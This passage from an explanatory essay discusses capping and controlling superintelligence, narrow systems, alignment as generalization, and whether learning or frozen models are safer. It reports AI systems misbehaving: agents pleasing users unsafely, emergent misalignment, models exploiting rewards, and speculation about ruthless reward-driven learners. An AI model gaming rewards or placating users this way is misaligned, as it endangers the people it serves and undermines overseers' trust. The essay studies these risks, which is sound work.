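Sutskever also thought it would help if the power of the strongest superintelligence were "somehow capped", though he wasn't sure how. He worried that a very powerful system could pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results. He raised the possibility of not building a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense. People pursue a reward, tire of it and move on to another, which limits how far they go.

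A year later, on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of his former company, OpenAI, made a similar proposal to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says that monitoring and alignment will limit progress for now, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

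The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that they didn't know how to design a way to do this.

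OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls as the pretraining loss falls. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss what a system learns after release. A system that fills a notebook with a year of medical experience might become a far better doctor without predicting OpenAI's test text any better. A cap on a system that learns after release would need to cover what it can become, perhaps by limiting its computing power, its memory or the number of copies that share their lessons. Sutskever said that an AI could be really powerful if it ran on a continent-sized cluster. A limit on computing power would address that case, but would do less about a small system with an unusually good learning method, which his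 company is trying to invent.

### Narrow systems and reliable generalization

Sutskever also suggested building many superintelligent AIs, each useful in a narrow field. A system that knows only litigation can't design a virus, but a fast learner stays narrow only while its experience does. An owner who wants a litigation system to help with a biotech patent case will give it biology papers to read. To keep the system narrow, the developer would have to prevent some kinds of learning, which would partly defeat the purpose of a general learner. Emergent misalignment is also evidence that narrow training can have broad effects.

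Sutskever's most theoretical idea was that alignment is largely a problem of generalization. He said that a model's abilities to learn human values and to pursue them are both fragile, and that this could be an example of the poor generalization he sees throughout current AI. Alignment might become much easier if models generalized as reliably as people do, but he said this question can't be answered yet.

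Some of the evidence fits this. Shao and colleagues gave agents invented memories of which past actions had earned good feedback. One medical agent, which had apparently learned that reassurance pleases patients, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. A person with the same experience would know that the lesson didn't apply to a gunshot wound. The researchers wrote the memories to be tempting, but without any memories, the same models chose no unsafe actions in the tests.

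Other evidence suggests that better generalization isn't enough. An assistant that generalized perfectly from a year of ratings could correctly conclude that customers reward speed, and it would then skip the phone call in every new situation where speed pleased people. In emergent misalignment, the model seems to generalize too far, extending a lesson about code to its behavior everywhere, and larger models do this more. A learner also needs to infer the right goal from what people reward, even though they often reward the wrong thing.

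### Whether a learner or a finished model is safer

The case for releasing a learner is that it could start with little dangerous knowledge. Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old doesn't know how to make a pathogen, whereas a finished system with every profession's knowledge knows how from its first day. A learner is also easier to correct. After the first attempted fraud, the firm could teach its payment assistant why the phone call matters, and the assistant might learn this that same afternoon. A frozen model would keep making the same mistake until someone changed its instructions or released a new version.

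The first advantage depends on how the developer builds the learner. If it begins with pretraining on most of the internet, as current models do, it will know a good deal of microbiology from the start. The second advantage carries a risk, because a careless or malicious customer can teach the assistant by the same means as the firm.

An advantage of a frozen model is that everyone uses the system the developer tested. Any fault is the same everywhere, and the developer can withdraw the model or return to an earlier version, unless it has published the weights. A developer can also keep old copies of a system that learns after release, but the longer the system has been learning, the more is lost by going back. A firm whose assistant has spent a year learning its business would lose what the assistant learned in that year, and might well prefer to live with a moderate fault.

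One compromise is to let the system learn but keep what it learns separate until someone has checked it. The assistant would collect notes and proposed updates, the developer would test them against the original version, and customers would use a fixed version between updates. Learning would be slower, and the tests would still miss some faults, but the developer could correct or recall the system. This is the most reasonable choice for systems like today's, whose learning after release is limited.

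In Shapira's interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes discusses AI that can learn as the human brain does, well enough to start companies and invent new science. He expects it to come from reinforcement learning more than from language models, and to be far more ruthless than today's assistants. Today's models learned much of their friendly behavior from human writing and from training on good answers. He thinks human kindness ultimately comes from the brain's reward function, which makes people want friends and approval. A brain-like learner without some equivalent of these social instincts would have less reason to care about anyone, and researchers don't yet know how to write a reward function that would produce them.

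Patel (2026) explains in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that a main disagreement between the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo was also over whether the good behavior of present models is evidence about how later ones will behave. The experiments on learning agents don't settle this question. The models in them mostly became too eager to finish a task or please a user, which is much milder than ruthlessness. But the models in *Shallow Beliefs* became misaligned when they learned to exploit their rewards, and Byrnes's learners would depend much more heavily on rewards.
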